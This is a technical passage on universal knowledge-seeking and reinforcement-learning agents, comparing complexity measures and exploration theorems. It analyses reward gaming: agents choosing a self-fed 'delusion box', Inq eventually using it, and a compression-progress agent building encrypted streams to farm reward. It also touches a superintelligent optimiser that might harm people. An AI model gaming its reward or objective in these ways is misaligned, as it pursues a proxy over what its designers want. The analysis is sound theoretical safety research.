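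The coin of unknown bias shows why the theorems are about countable classes. Its bias could be any of the uncountably many numbers between 0 and 1, and the sum of 0.72/n grows without bound, so the coin can keep supplying information forever. It supplies only about 9.4 bits in the first million flips. If the agent knew that the bias was one of 1,024 equally likely values, the coin could supply at most 10 bits in total.

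### When the true environment is missing

The theorems need the true environment to be in the agent's class. Without it, KL-KSA can treat ordinary noise as evidence again.

Suppose a coin is fair, but the agent considers only two possibilities, that the probability of heads is 1/4 or that it is 3/4. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of 3/4 by three, and each tail divides them by three. Since heads and tails are equally likely, the odds rise and fall without settling. Whenever the numbers of heads and tails are equal, the agent again considers the two possibilities equally likely and expects to gain 0.19 bits of information from the next flip. In 10,000 flips this happens about 80 times on average. If no other action offers more information, the agent can keep flipping the coin forever, gaining information each time its belief shifts from one wrong hypothesis to the other.

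The agent may also stop flipping the coin too early. After five more heads than tails, it is 99.6 per cent sure that the probability of heads is 3/4, and it expects only about 0.003 bits of information from another flip. It then leaves the coin for almost any other experiment, even if its belief is false, and sees no reason to return.

The universal class includes the fair coin, so the ideal agent wouldn't make this mistake. The class leaves out only environments whose probabilities no program can compute, which could include a world containing another agent like KL-KSA, whose behaviour isn't computable. A practical agent has a far smaller class and will usually face a world that isn't in it. Its resistance to noise depends on having at least one hypothesis that describes the noise correctly.

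### Facts that the agent puts down to chance

A class of stochastic environments creates another difficulty because it lets the agent attribute too much to chance. The corridor calculation treated the object's eight possible rooms as eight environments. But the universal class also contains a single stochastic environment in which the object starts in a random room, and this environment gives exactly the same probabilities as the average of the eight.

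The search would be worthless to an agent that believed only in this ninth environment. Finding the object would reduce the agent's uncertainty about where it was, but would teach the agent nothing about which environment was true. The detector readings would be noise, like the symbols on the tile.

An agent that considers all nine environments gives the search an intermediate value. Let p be the total weight of the eight specific environments. Each of these diverges from the mixture by 3 bits over the whole search, and the ninth diverges by 0, so the search is worth 3p bits. Naming a room takes about three bits, so a prior based on description length gives each specific environment about an eighth of the ninth's weight. The eight together then weigh about as much as the ninth, so p is about 1/2 and the search is worth about 1.5 bits.

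No observation can change p. If the agent finds the object in the third room, it rules out seven of the specific environments, and the ninth environment loses seven eighths of its weight relative to the specific one that remains. The ratio between the total weights of the two kinds of explanation stays the same. So the agent's interest in finding the object depends partly on a choice in the prior that evidence can't correct.

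The designers could avoid this by choosing the class themselves, so that its environments differ in the facts they want the agent to discover. They would then have to decide in advance which uncertainties count as ignorance and which as chance, a choice the universal class was supposed to make unnecessary.

### An endless supply of new coins

KL-KSA loses interest in any one coin, but it could move on to another. Suppose a machine supplies a new coin at every step, and the agent treats each coin's bias as a separate unknown with a uniform prior. The first flip of a new coin is always worth 0.28 bits, more than the second flip of an old one, so the agent flips each coin once and discards it. With a discount factor of 0.9, it values this strategy at about 2.8 bits.

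There is a laboratory next to the machine. After 20 steps of preparation that reveal nothing, an experiment there would identify which of 1,024 equally likely laws governs the rest of the world. The result is worth 10 bits, but the delay reduces its value to about 1.2. Returning to the coins afterwards adds 0.3, for a total of about 1.5 bits. The agent prefers the coins, and because the choice is the same at every step, it never does the experiment.

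With less discounting, the agent would go to the laboratory. At a discount factor of 0.99, the experiment followed by the coins is worth about 31 bits, and the coins alone are worth about 28. But a longer preparation, or a machine whose coins yielded more information, would make the agent prefer the coins alone again.

For the ideal agent, this can't go on forever if the world belongs to its class. If the machine draws each bias at random, a short program describes the draw, and the agent gradually shifts its belief to that program. It then treats the next coin's bias as chance, like the object's room in the ninth environment, and flipping the coin loses its value. This shift isn't guaranteed to be quick. A practical agent that estimates each coin's bias separately, with no model of the machine, would never make it.

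A finite supply of trivial facts can also occupy the agent for a very long time. A directory of a million random ten-digit telephone numbers contains about 33 million bits, while a physical law might take a thousand. If the agent treats the numbers as fixed facts about its environment, each entry it reads is worth 33 bits, and few experiments offer as much in one step. KL-KSA values a bit about the law and a bit about a telephone number equally, even though the law would let the agent predict things everywhere it went and the number is almost useless for predicting anything else.

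## Penalising complexity and rewarding structure

An objective that counted only structure might rank a physical law above a telephone directory. Kolmogorov complexity cannot serve as this objective, because random strings have the highest complexity. An agent whose utility was the complexity of its observations would stay in front of the random tile, since each observation adds about 4 bits.

*Defining and Generating Compositional Structure* (2026) criticises K(x) for lumping together meaningful structure and irreducible randomness. Several measures are meant to separate the two. We can test them on four sources that each give the agent a million bits, including one of only zeros, one of the binary digits of π, and one of fair coin flips.

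The fourth is a film of a simulated world of a million cells, which follow simple rules but keep forming new patterns. The film has 100 frames, each showing a window of 10,000 cells, and the world advances 1,000 steps between frames. Suppose the rules take 500 bits to write down and the starting pattern takes 1,000. Suppose also that a program for π takes 500 bits and a program for the zeros takes 50.

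The coin flips then have a complexity of about a million bits, and the film has only 1,500. *A Unified Paradigm of Organized Complexity and Semantic Information Theory* (2016) criticises Kolmogorov complexity for giving random objects high scores and some highly organised objects low ones. These organised objects score low because a short program can produce them through a long computation.

### Two-part codes and sophistication

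In 1973 Kolmogorov suggested splitting a description into two parts. The first describes a set S of strings that share some regularity, and serves as the model. The second says which member of S is the string x, which takes log₂|S| bits. The total length is

K(S) + log₂|S|.

Suppose a million-bit string is random except that every bit appears twice in a row. If S contains all million-bit strings, the model takes about 50 bits and the second part a million. If S contains only the strings with doubled bits, the model takes perhaps 100 bits and the second part 500,000, so about 50 more bits of model save half a million bits in the second part. Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026), in *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress*, use savings of this kind to tell discovery from memorising. An extra bit of model that only halves the set leaves the total unchanged, so the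 total falls only when the model captures a regularity.

The set that contains nothing but x also has a total of about 500,100 bits, all of it in the model. Moshe Koppel's measure, sophistication, therefore takes the smallest model that does the job. In the version for sets that *Quantifying the Rise and Fall of Complexity in Closed Systems* (2014) uses, it is

soph(x) = min K(S), over all sets S that contain x and satisfy K(S) + log₂|S| ≤ K(x) + c,

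where c is a tolerance of a few bits. The doubled string has a sophistication of about 100 bits. For the coin flips, the set of all strings is already good enough, so their sophistication is about 50 bits. An early definition quoted in *Kolmogorov Last Discovery?* (2023) calls the description of a random string's structure "empty".

This looks like the right treatment of the telephone directory, because its random digits all go into the second part, however many there are, and only its layout counts.

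With a tolerance of 150 bits, the film's sophistication is only about 100 bits, although the natural model seems to be its rules, with the starting pattern as the second part, which would give a sophistication of 500 bits. A much cruder model is nearly as short. Let S contain everything that some 1,500-bit program can print within a trillion steps. Describing S takes perhaps 100 bits, because the description doesn't include the cells or rules. There are at most 2^1500 such programs, so the total is at most 1,600 bits, which is 100 more than the film's complexity and within the tolerance. Under this model, the film's rules are encoded in the second part, which was supposed to hold the noise.

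The same trick works for π and for anything else that a short program can compute in a reasonable time. A string can only have high sophistication if every short program for it takes extremely long to run. *Sophistication vs Logical Depth* (2013) makes this precise with the Busy Beaver function, the longest time that a program of a given length can run before it stops. The computing time a string needs equals the Busy Beaver function of its sophistication, up to a small error in the sophistication. The Busy Beaver function grows faster than any computable function, so a film that a physical computer could render has almost no sophistication.

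Finzi and colleagues reach the same conclusion using the example of two fluids mixing. The swirls are extremely complex, but an observer with unlimited computing power could reproduce them from the physical laws and some random starting data. They also note that highly sophisticated strings exist, although nobody can identify one. Their own measure therefore limits the observer's computing time and counts the size of the model in the best two-part code that the observer can run within that limit. As with the Game of Life, an observer who can't simulate the film may need a model larger than the rules. This measure comes much closer to what people mean by structure, but the score depends on the time limit.

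### Effective complexity

The physicists Murray Gell-Mann and Seth Lloyd proposed a similar split, with a probability distribution E in place of the set. The total information is K(E) + H(E), where H(E) is the entropy of E. The first term, K(E), is the effective complexity. *Compression, Regularity, Randomness and Emergent Structure* (2025) describes effective complexity as the Kolmogorov complexity of the simplest description of the regularities in the data.

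Effective complexity depends heavily on what counts as a regularity. If the rules of the film count, its effective complexity is 500 bits, the same as that of π. Someone who cares only about the proportions of zeros and ones would choose a much simpler distribution for both the film and π, and would put π in the same class as the coin flips.

Sophistication and effective complexity are measures for strings and other data. Nobody seems to have defined a universal agent that uses either as its utility.

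### Logical depth

Charles Bennett's logical depth counts computing time instead of bits. An object is deep if it takes a long time to compute from its shortest description, or from one that is almost as short:

depth(x) = min time(p), over all programs p that print x and have at most K(x) + s bits.

The tolerance s prevents a slow program from determining the result just because it is one bit shorter than a fast one. The zeros are shallow because a short program prints them about as fast as any program can. The coin flips are also shallow because their shortest program contains the whole string and only has to copy it out.

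Producing the film takes a million cell updates for each of 100,000 steps, or 100 billion in total, if there is no shortcut. The film is this deep because it doesn't show every cell at every step. If it did, each bit on the screen would take only one update, and the film would be hardly deeper for its length than the zeros.

Whether the digits of π are deeper than the film depends on s. A simple program takes roughly a trillion steps to compute a million digits, and a longer program with faster multiplication takes roughly ten billion. The digits are deeper than the film if s is too small to allow the faster program, and shallower otherwise.

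Several writers have suggested logical depth as a goal or a standard of value, though none of these proposals defines a universal agent. Vidal and Delahaye's *Universal Ethics* proposes an ethics for all intelligent beings, including machines, that treats organised complexity as valuable in itself and measures it by logical depth. Zenil discusses a computational ethics for AI, and accepts that the ideal version would be uncomputable and that practical guidance would have to come from restricted versions. Brown and Ventura (2022) report that Mondol and Brown use depth to judge the quality of a creative program's output.

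A LessWrong post, *Proposal*, comes closer. It asks what an all-powerful optimiser should maximise if human history is to continue, and suggests

f(u) = D(u | r) / D(u).

Here u is a future state of the universe, r is a record of human history, and D(u | r) is the depth of u for a computer that already has the record. The formula gives its highest score, 1, when the record is no help at all in computing the future, which is the opposite of what its author wanted. After a long exchange with critics, the author conceded that something was seriously wrong with the formulas. The follow-up, *Depth-based supercontroller objectives, take 2*, switched to

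g(u) = D(u) − D(u | r),

the computing time that the record saves.

This version rewards futures that build on human history, but g(u) is at most about D(r), because the record can't save much more time than it would take to compute the record itself. A universe with no living people would already score that much if it contained a complete archive of human history, even if nothing else in it had any depth.

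Critics of the first version had raised similar worries. One suggested that the optimiser might make people carry out the steps of a huge computation, which would be deep relative to humanity and miserable for them. The author replied that such a computation would gain little from using people, but neither side had a model to prove its claim. Both posts describe their objectives as incomputable, and neither offers a way to approximate them.

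### Compression progress

Jürgen Schmidhuber's proposal is the one in this group that specifies a complete agent. The agent stores its whole history, a compressor keeps looking for shorter ways to encode it, and the agent receives a reward whenever the compressor improves. Schmidhuber (2008), in *Driven by Compression Progress*, defines this reward as

r(t+1) = C(p(t), h) − C(p(t+1), h),

where h is the history up to step t+1, p(t) and p(t+1) are the old and new compressors, and C is the number of bits each needs for the same history. An alternative version of C adds the logarithm of the running time, so that saving one bit is worth as much as halving the time.

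Schmidhuber calls data interesting only while an agent's compressor is still getting better at compressing it. A dark room and a screen of white noise are therefore equally boring to the agent, because it fully compresses the first almost at once and can never compress the second.

Nothing would be interesting to an ideal compressor, though, because it would always find the shortest program immediately and could never improve. Schmidhuber assumes a weaker, computable compressor and combines it with an ideal planner. He names AIXI as the best possible way to choose actions for this reward, and also lists simpler systems that researchers had built since 1990 using approximations of the idea.

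Adding up the rewards over the agent's life shows what it would aim for. Each observation costs some bits when it arrives, according to the compressor of that moment, and each improvement removes some bits from the total. Therefore

total reward = bits added as observations arrived − bits in the final compressed history.

Every coin flip permanently adds one bit to the compressed data, so the agent earns nothing from coin flips. If the compressor finds the program for π after 10,000 digits, the agent earns about 9,500 bits, and later digits add nothing because the compressor can predict them. If it finds the program only after a million digits, the agent earns about 999,500 bits. The agent therefore earns about a hundred times more from the later discovery, unless it discounts the future steeply.

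Eliezer Yudkowsky described a way to exploit this when Schmidhuber presented the idea at the Singularity Summit in 2009. The agent could build a device that picks a random secret key, uses it to encrypt a long run of zeros, and reveals the key at the end. The encrypted stream looks like coin flips, so a million bits of it add a million bits to the compressed history. Once the device reveals a 128-bit key, the compressor can store the stream in little more than 128 bits, and the agent is rewarded for saving nearly a million bits. It can then start again with a new key.

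That is almost one bit of reward for every bit observed. Science can hardly match this rate, because each law the compressor learns lets it encode later observations in fewer bits, which leaves less reward to gain. An ideal planner may even correctly predict from the start that the stream contains only zeros, but its reward depends on the weaker compressor.

In *Compression Progress, Pseudorandomness, & Hyperbolic Discounting*, Looks (2010) makes the related point, credited to Rayhawk, that not everything interesting by this definition interests people. The cipher device is a serious objection to using compression progress as the only goal of a powerful optimiser. It doesn't refute compression progress as an account of human curiosity, since people rarely have the chance to build such a device.

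A practical agent also has to decide where to look before it knows how much it will learn. Herrmann and Schmidhuber ask whether past progress predicts future progress. They imagine a search through ever larger models of a string. If the last improvement came with a model of m bits and the search has now reached t bits, the probability of any further improvement is roughly

2^(−(t − m)),

up to a factor that grows slowly with the length of the string. Each further bit without success halves the chance. They prove this for strings drawn from two kinds of prior, one that favours short strings and one that favours strings with short programs, and experiments with three simple computing systems showed the same trend.

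This gives a bounded agent a reason to leave the random tile without having to prove it is random. The agent would leave an encrypted stream for the same reason, unless it knew that the key was coming. It would also give up on the rare source whose next regularity lies far beyond the last. A third prior, which penalises programs for running time as well as length, makes the chance of further improvement even lower, practically zero.

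### Steeper priors

Another option is to leave the utility alone and punish complexity more heavily in the agent's beliefs. In place of AIXI's 2^(−K(ν)), a steeper prior would use

w(ν) ∝ 2^(−β · K(ν)), with β greater than 1.

Any such β makes the entropy of the prior finite, which an undiscounted KL-KSA needs, but it also slows learning. With β = 2, an environment that takes 1,000 bits to describe needs about 2,000 bits of evidence to overcome its low starting weight. *On the Foundations of Universal Sequence Prediction* argues that essentially no other reasonable prior leads to much better predictions than 2^(−K), so such a β should not improve predictions much.

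A steeper prior does not stop Shannon-KSA from seeking noise. "A tile that shows random symbols" is a very short description, so the complexity penalty barely lowers its prior weight. Shannon-KSA would become sure of this description sooner and would still gain 4 bits from every observation of the tile.

For KL-KSA, the penalty does reduce the value of trivial facts. Under AIXI's prior, the search for the object in the corridor was worth about 1.5 bits. With β = 2, each environment that fixes the object's room weighs a sixty-fourth as much as the one that chooses the room at random. Together, these eight environments have a ninth of the total weight, and the search is worth only 0.33 bits.

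Unfortunately, the penalty has the same effect on physical laws. The class also contains a simple environment that draws its physical law at random from a long list, and a steep prior gives that environment more weight than one with a particular law. The agent then attributes the law to chance, as it does the telephone numbers.

### The four sources compared

The table applies each measure to the four sources, using the illustrative lengths above. The entries for compression progress are for a hypothetical compressor that recognises the zeros at once and any other regularity only at the end.

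| Measure | Zeros | Digits of π | Coin flips | Film |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kolmogorov complexity | 50 bits | 500 bits | 1,000,000 bits | 1,500 bits |
| Two-part code, model + rest | 50 + 0 bits | 500 + 0 bits | 50 + 1,000,000 bits | 500 + 1,000 bits |
| Sophistication, tolerance of 150 bits | 50 bits | 100 bits | 50 bits | 100 bits |
| Effective complexity, if the rules count | 50 bits | 500 bits | 50 bits | 500 bits |
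| Logical depth, small tolerance | A million steps | A trillion steps | A million steps | 100 billion steps |
| Compression progress | A few bits | 999,500 bits | 0 bits | 998,500 bits |
| Evidence needed when β = 2 | 100 bits | 1,000 bits | 100 bits, as a random source | 3,000 bits |

Sophistication, effective complexity, depth and compression progress all give the coin flips a low score, so an agent built on any of them would have no reason to watch a television showing static. None of them scores the film clearly higher than π, although the film seems to offer far more to learn. If the compressor learns in stages, compression progress at least rewards the many partial discoveries it makes in the film, whereas it gives no reward for π until the compressor finds a program that generates it.

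The numbers in the table depend on the choice of reference machine. If changing the machine shifts every complexity by 200 bits, the effect on the coin flips' million bits is negligible, but the shift is larger than the sophistication of any source in the table. Depth is also affected because a different machine may run at a different speed. Herrmann and Schmidhuber avoid this by measuring time on the Busy Beaver scale, but that involves running times that no physical computer could reach.

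The choice of tolerance matters as well. It moved the film's sophistication between 500 and 100 bits, and decided whether π was deeper than the film. *Unsupervised Learning in Complex Systems* (2023) notes that Koppel's definition may be unstable for this reason, and describes a variant called coarse sophistication, which charges for the tolerance instead of fixing it:

csoph(x) = min over c of [soph(x) with tolerance c + c].

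The film's score is then at most about 200 bits, 100 for the crude model and 100 for the tolerance it needs. The score of π is also at most about 200 bits. The arbitrary threshold is gone, but the two sources still score the same.

Compression progress with a computable compressor is the only one of these measures that can be computed. Sophistication is especially hard to approximate because, as *Quantifying the Rise and Fall of Complexity in Closed Systems* points out, it requires searching for both the best model and the best description of x under that model. *Compression, Regularity, Randomness and Emergent Structure* mentions ordinary compression programs such as LZMA as practical stand-ins. These programs work mainly by finding repeated passages, so they would barely shorten the digits of π, and an agent that relied on them would treat π as noise.

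### How the delusion box comes back

An agent whose utility was simply −K of its observations would behave like the 2011 prediction agent and set its delusion box to a constant signal. A milder penalty can have the same effect. Shannon-KSA's expected utility is information plus noise, so the obvious repair is to subtract the noise, multiplied by some factor λ:

u = information + noise − λ · noise = information + (1 − λ) · noise.

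With λ = 0 this is Shannon-KSA, and with λ = 1 it is KL-KSA. If λ is below 1, noise remains attractive. With λ = 0.5, for example, the random tile is worth 2 bits per look. If λ is above 1, the agent can avoid a noisy observation even when it would learn something from it. The first flip of a coin of unknown bias contains 0.28 bits of information and 0.72 bits of noise. With λ = 2 its value is −0.44 bits, so an agent that considers only the next flip does not flip the coin and never learns its bias.

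A constant signal from the box has neither information nor noise, so it is worth 0. If looking at the real world gives 0.1 bits of information and 0.5 bits of noise per step, the box is the better choice when λ is above 1.2. As the agent learns, the information shrinks while the noise remains, which lowers this threshold. At 0.01 bits of information, it is 1.02. In a noisy world, the agent will therefore eventually choose the box for any λ above 1.

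Rewarding structure also gives an agent a reason to use the box, because the box can run programs. An agent that maximised the depth of its observations could have the box carry out a long calculation and display the results, without looking at the world. An agent that maximised compression progress could have the box display encrypted zeros and then the key, if a random source were available to choose the key. These inputs are neither constant nor pure noise, so a rule against both would not exclude them.

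KL-KSA avoids the penalty problem only because λ is exactly 1 and an ideal agent can calculate the noise exactly. A practical agent would have to estimate the noise. If it subtracted that estimate from its measured surprise, and the estimate was a fifth too high, it would behave as if λ were 1.2.

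## 2013 to 2026: knowledge seeking as the exploring part of a reward-driven agent

KL-KSA seeks only to learn, so it is of little use to anyone who wants a task done. In 2013, Lattimore's *Theory of general reinforcement learning* used it as the exploring part of a reward-driven agent called BayesExp. BayesExp pursues reward as AIXI does, but acts as KL-KSA for a while whenever there is enough left to learn. Unlike AIXI, which explores only when it expects to gain reward by exploring, BayesExp explores even when it expects to lose reward.

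### BayesExp line by line

The agent needs a threshold ε, which starts above zero and shrinks towards zero as time passes. It also needs an effective horizon H, the number of steps that carry all but a fraction ε of the weight of future rewards. With a discount factor of 0.9, H is 22 steps when ε is 0.1 and 44 steps when ε is 0.01. As Leike sets it out, the agent then repeats a short loop:

1. Work out the most information that any plan can be expected to yield over the next H steps.
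2. If the answer is more than ε, follow the most informative plan for H steps.
3. Otherwise, take the one action that AIXI would take.

The agent explores for a whole horizon because the information may come only at the end of a plan, as in an experiment that needs 20 steps of preparation. It exploits for just one step at a time, since any new observation could make exploring worthwhile again.

The two levers from the first section show how BayesExp differs from AIXI. AIXI keeps pulling the lever with the known reward of 1/2 because it assigns the second lever only a 1/20 chance of working. If ε starts at 0.5 bits, BayesExp doesn't test the second lever at first, since it expects to learn only 0.29 bits from the test. Pulling the known lever doesn't change that value, but ε keeps falling, and the agent runs the test once ε drops below 0.29. If the second lever works, the agent's reward doubles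 permanently. If it doesn't, the agent has lost at most 12 steps of reward, or 6 in total, and has nothing more to learn from that lever.

### Why the average shortfall disappears

BayesExp is weakly asymptotically optimal in all computable stochastic environments, which AIXI is not. Leike and Hutter outline a proof in three parts.

The first part concerns the steps on which the agent pursues reward, when no plan offers more than ε bits of information. As in the prediction theorem for KL-KSA, the agent can then predict the results of every plan fairly accurately, including plans it doesn't carry out. The plan it expects to bring the most reward is therefore close to the best one in the true environment. AIXI is guaranteed accurate predictions only for the plan it follows.

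The second part shows that exploration becomes rare. The calculation is simplest for a prior with a finite entropy of E bits. The agent can't expect to gain more than E bits over its life, and every exploration phase up to step t offers more than ε, so it expects at most E/ε phases. Exploration therefore takes up at most this share of the first t steps:

E · H / (ε · t).

With a discount factor of 0.9 and ε = 1/√t, the share is at most 6.6 per cent per bit of entropy at step one million, and about 0.1 per cent at step ten billion. These figures are the agent's own expectations, and in the true environment μ the bound is larger by a factor of 1/w(μ), which doesn't grow with time. The threshold must not fall too fast, because with ε = 1/t the bound would never shrink.

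The third part combines the other two. The agent does nearly as well as possible on most steps, and the exploring steps are too rare to affect the long-run average.

The argument fails if the agent becomes far-sighted too quickly. Suppose the reward at step t has a weight of 1/t². To cover nine tenths of the remaining weight, the agent has to look about 9,000 steps ahead at step 1,000, and nine million steps ahead at step one million. A single exploration phase would then last nine times as long as the agent's life so far. Leike and Hutter report that no agent can be weakly optimal unless its effective horizon grows more slowly than time, and that this condition is also enough for BayesExp to be weakly optimal.

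### What an entropy-seeking explorer would do

Suppose BayesExp used Shannon-KSA instead of KL-KSA, and the levers were next to the random tile. With a horizon of 22 steps, watching the tile is worth 88 bits. This value never falls, while the threshold does, so the agent would eventually explore at every step from then on. It would do so by watching the tile, and would never test the second lever. AIXI at least collects 1/2 per step from the lever it knows.

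A fixed threshold above 88 bits would stop the agent from watching the tile, but it would also rule out almost every real experiment. KL-KSA assigns the tile zero value, so BayesExp ignores it.

Like KL-KSA, BayesExp values information regardless of what it is about. If the levers are next to the telephone directory with a million random numbers, each entry provides 33 bits of information, and the agent reads the whole directory before it returns to the levers. The optimality theorem allows this because a million steps make no difference to an average over an infinite life.

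### Exploring only what affects reward

*Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Exploration* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2014) gives a version of BayesExp, for a finite list of K environments, that searches fewer policies. It considers only those that would be best in some environment still on its list, plus the one that is best under the mixture. For each policy, it compares every environment's predictions with the mixture's over the next d steps, using total variation distance, which is the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. If the largest distance is above a fixed threshold, the agent follows the policy that produced it for d steps. It would read the telephone directory only if the best policy in some environment involved reading it.

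The agent also keeps a running total of squared distances for each environment, and removes an environment from the list when its total is too high for it to plausibly be the true one. Every exploration phase adds at least a certain amount to one of the totals, so the number of phases is limited.

Lattimore and Hutter could therefore bound the number of steps on which the agent falls short of the optimum by more than a chosen tolerance. For four environments, a discount factor of 0.9, a tolerance of 0.5 out of a possible 10 and 95 per cent confidence, their formula gives hundreds of millions of steps. The bound grows slightly faster than K, the number of environments, so it provides no guarantee for the infinite class of all computable environments. They also proved that for some lists of environments no algorithm could do much better.

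Leike (2016), in *Exploration Potential*, measured the exploration still needed in units of reward instead of bits. The exploration potential is

EP = Σ w(ν | h) · |V(ν, π_ν) − V̂(π_ν)|, summed over all environments ν.

Here π_ν is the best policy for environment ν, V(ν, π_ν) is its value there, and V̂(π_ν) is the agent's current estimate of the policy's value. In the lever example, let a reward of 1 at every step have a total value of 1. If the second lever works, the best policy is to test it, which has a value of 0.9. The agent estimates this policy's value at 0.47 and gives the environment where the lever works a weight of 1/20, so that environment contributes about 0.02 to EP. The other environment contributes nothing, because the agent already knows the first lever's reward exactly. EP stays at 0.02 until the agent tests the second lever, then falls to zero, and the directory adds nothing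 to it no matter how many numbers it contains.

Leike proved that if EP tends to zero, an agent that gradually stops exploring becomes optimal in the limit. The converse also holds if every environment has a clearly unique best policy. To contrast EP with information gain, Leike uses three slot machines that pay 0.6, 0.5 and −1 on average, with equal noise. Every pull is equally informative, so an agent that seeks information keeps using the third machine for a constant share of its pulls, long after it is obviously the worst.

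An agent can also explore without measuring information. In Thompson sampling, it draws an environment at random, acts as if that environment were the true one for one effective horizon, and then draws again. On average, one draw in 20 makes it test the second lever. Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016), in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments*, proved that this agent's expected shortfall tends to zero in any countable class of stochastic environments.

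### Inq and the strong form of optimality

None of these agents was shown to meet the strong form of asymptotic optimality, which requires the shortfall to vanish at every late step. Lattimore and Hutter proved in 2011 that this is impossible, but only for deterministic policies, which always take the same action after the same history. Such an agent's value drops each time it gives up reward to explore, but if it stops exploring, it may miss a lever that starts to work later.

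An agent that explores at random can avoid the dilemma by letting its probability of exploring fall toward zero slowly enough that it still explores infinitely often. For example, if the probability at step t is 1/t, it explores about 14 times in the first million steps and another 14 times by step one trillion. The expected loss of reward from exploring at any one step approaches zero over time.

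In 2019 Michael Cohen, Elliot Catt and Marcus Hutter used this idea to design the Inquisitive Reinforcement Learner, or Inq. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* builds it from "expeditions", plans of m steps that maximise expected information gain. At every step, Inq considers expeditions of every length m, including those it could have started up to m − 1 steps ago. It takes the next action of each expedition with probability

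min{1/(m²(m + 1)), η · expected information gain},

where η is a constant. With the remaining probability, it takes the action that AIXI would take. For each length m there are at most m possible starting points, so together they get a probability of at most 1/(m(m + 1)). Adding this up over all lengths gives 1, so the probabilities never exceed 1 in total.

Inq doesn't commit to finishing an expedition. To complete a ten-step expedition by drawing it at every step, Inq has to draw it ten times in a row, each time with a probability of at most 1/1,100. The chance of that is less than one in 10^30, although other expeditions may recommend some of the same actions. Cohen, Catt and Hutter accept this apparent inefficiency because the value of an agent locked into long expeditions would plummet repeatedly.

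They proved that Inq's value approaches the optimum with probability 1 in every computable stochastic environment. Their prior is slightly steeper than AIXI's, which makes the prior's entropy finite. If the probability of some expedition repeatedly rose above a fixed positive level, Inq would complete such expeditions infinitely often and expect to gain more information than this finite entropy allows. So all these probabilities tend to zero, and so does the expected information gain. Inq then predicts the results of every plan accurately, and nearly always takes the action it expects to bring the most reward.

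The random tile would ruin this design too if Inq measured entropy. Each expedition would be worth at least 4 bits, so with η = 1 its probability would stay at its maximum. The total probability of exploring would approach 1, so Inq would almost never pursue reward.

The theorem requires a horizon that doesn't keep growing. Cohen, Catt and Hutter tentatively suspect that no agent with a growing horizon can be strongly optimal in this class. An agent can also meet the standard after a disaster, such as destroying itself at the first step, because it can't do any better afterwards.

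Knowledge seeking does not protect Inq from self-delusion, because its goal is still reward. Suppose the world contains a delusion box that stays available, and honest behaviour can't earn a reward of 1 at every step. An agent that knew this environment would use the box to get that reward. Inq's value must approach that agent's value, so Inq will end up using the box too. AIXI might explore too little to find the box.

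### Approximating these agents with a program

No computable policy can be strongly optimal in all computable environments, so no program can run Inq exactly. Leike and Hutter set a lower standard, which a model meets if some program can keep revising its answer and eventually get it right. They consider this the minimum for an ideal model, because nothing a real computer does would approach a model that fell short of it.

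Near-optimal knowledge-seeking policies meet this standard, but Leike and Hutter could not prove that exactly optimal ones do, because of ties. Suppose two actions offer exactly the same expected information. A program can estimate both values more and more precisely, but which estimate is higher may keep changing forever, so a program that always picks the action with the higher estimate may never settle on one. If an error of about 0.01 bits is acceptable, the program can keep its current choice until the other action's estimate is more than 0.01 bits higher. Once the estimates vary by less than that, it stops switching.

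BayesExp relies on exactly optimal policies, so Leike and Hutter expect it doesn't meet the standard, and they designed a variant that does. The variant's exploring policy may fall short of the best by up to ε/2, and its reward-seeking policy by up to 2^(−t) at step t. Each exploration phase still offers more than ε/2 bits, so the bound on the number of phases only doubles, and the variant remains weakly optimal in all computable stochastic environments. But nobody can tell how long the program has to run before its answer is good, so the result doesn't help anyone build a practical agent.

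### Missing probability as death or as ignorance

Any agent that uses the mixture also has to deal with the probability that goes missing when programs stop producing output. Wyeth and Hutter dealt with this in 2025 when they extended AIXI to general utility functions, a framework meant to include Square-KSA and Shannon-KSA. Martin and colleagues interpret the missing probability as a chance of death, but Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that it tends to match a real one. A program that stops may just be a hypothesis that makes no further predictions.

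They suggest treating the missing probability as ignorance about what comes next. The agent then values a plan by assuming the worst possible continuation. The calculation uses the Choquet integral, which extends averaging to probabilities that don't add up to 1.

The choice of interpretation can change what an agent does. In one of their examples, a safe action always gives a reward of 1. Each risky action gives 2 with probability 1/2, and otherwise the environment ends. Rewards at successive steps are weighted by 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. If the missing probability means death, always taking the safe action is worth 1 and always taking the risky one is worth 2/3. If it means ignorance, and 1 and 2 are the only possible rewards, even the worst continuation gives 1 per step. The risky policy is then worth 4/3, so the agent prefers it. The two interpretations agree when rewards are never negative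 and 0 is a possible reward.

Shannon-KSA is not reliable under either interpretation. The table gives its value for the next observation in four cases, the first two from Leike and Hutter's example. The last column uses normalised probabilities.

| Action | Death | Ignorance | Normalised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informative, ends the environment 9 times in 10 | 0.43 bits | 4.3 bits | 1 bit |
| Uninformative, ends it 5 times in 10 | 0.5 bits | 1 bit | 0 bits |
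| Informative, never ends it | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Uninformative, ends it 99 times in 100 | 0.07 bits | 6.6 bits | 0 bits |

Treating missing probability as ignorance corrects the agent's choice between the first two actions, but the agent then prefers the fourth action to the third because it mistakes a very unlikely observation for a very informative one. Only normalisation ranks both pairs correctly. Wyeth and Hutter say there seems to be no canonical way to redistribute the missing probability, and suggest looking for one with a philosophical justification.

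Square-KSA has a further problem if missing probability means death. Its utility is never above 0, so it loses less by dying. It values the third action at −0.5 and the fourth at −0.0001, so it picks the fourth, which almost certainly kills it. Adding 1 to its utility at every step it survives changes the values to 0.5 and about 0.01, so it picks the third instead.

### A universal agent that explores at random

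Kim and Lee's *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) describes an agent, AIQI, that uses neither information gain nor a model of the environment. AIQI predicts how much discounted reward will follow each possible action and takes the action with the highest prediction. With a small fixed probability τ, it picks an action at random instead.

Kim and Lee proved that, with probability 1, AIQI can eventually stay as close to the optimum as its designers like. For a discount factor of 0.9 and a tolerance of 0.1, where the best possible value is 1, their theorem requires τ to be at most 0.001. Because τ never falls, the agent doesn't reach the exact optimum. The theorem also assumes that the agent's class of predictors includes the true probabilities of its future rewards, which depend on how the agent behaves.

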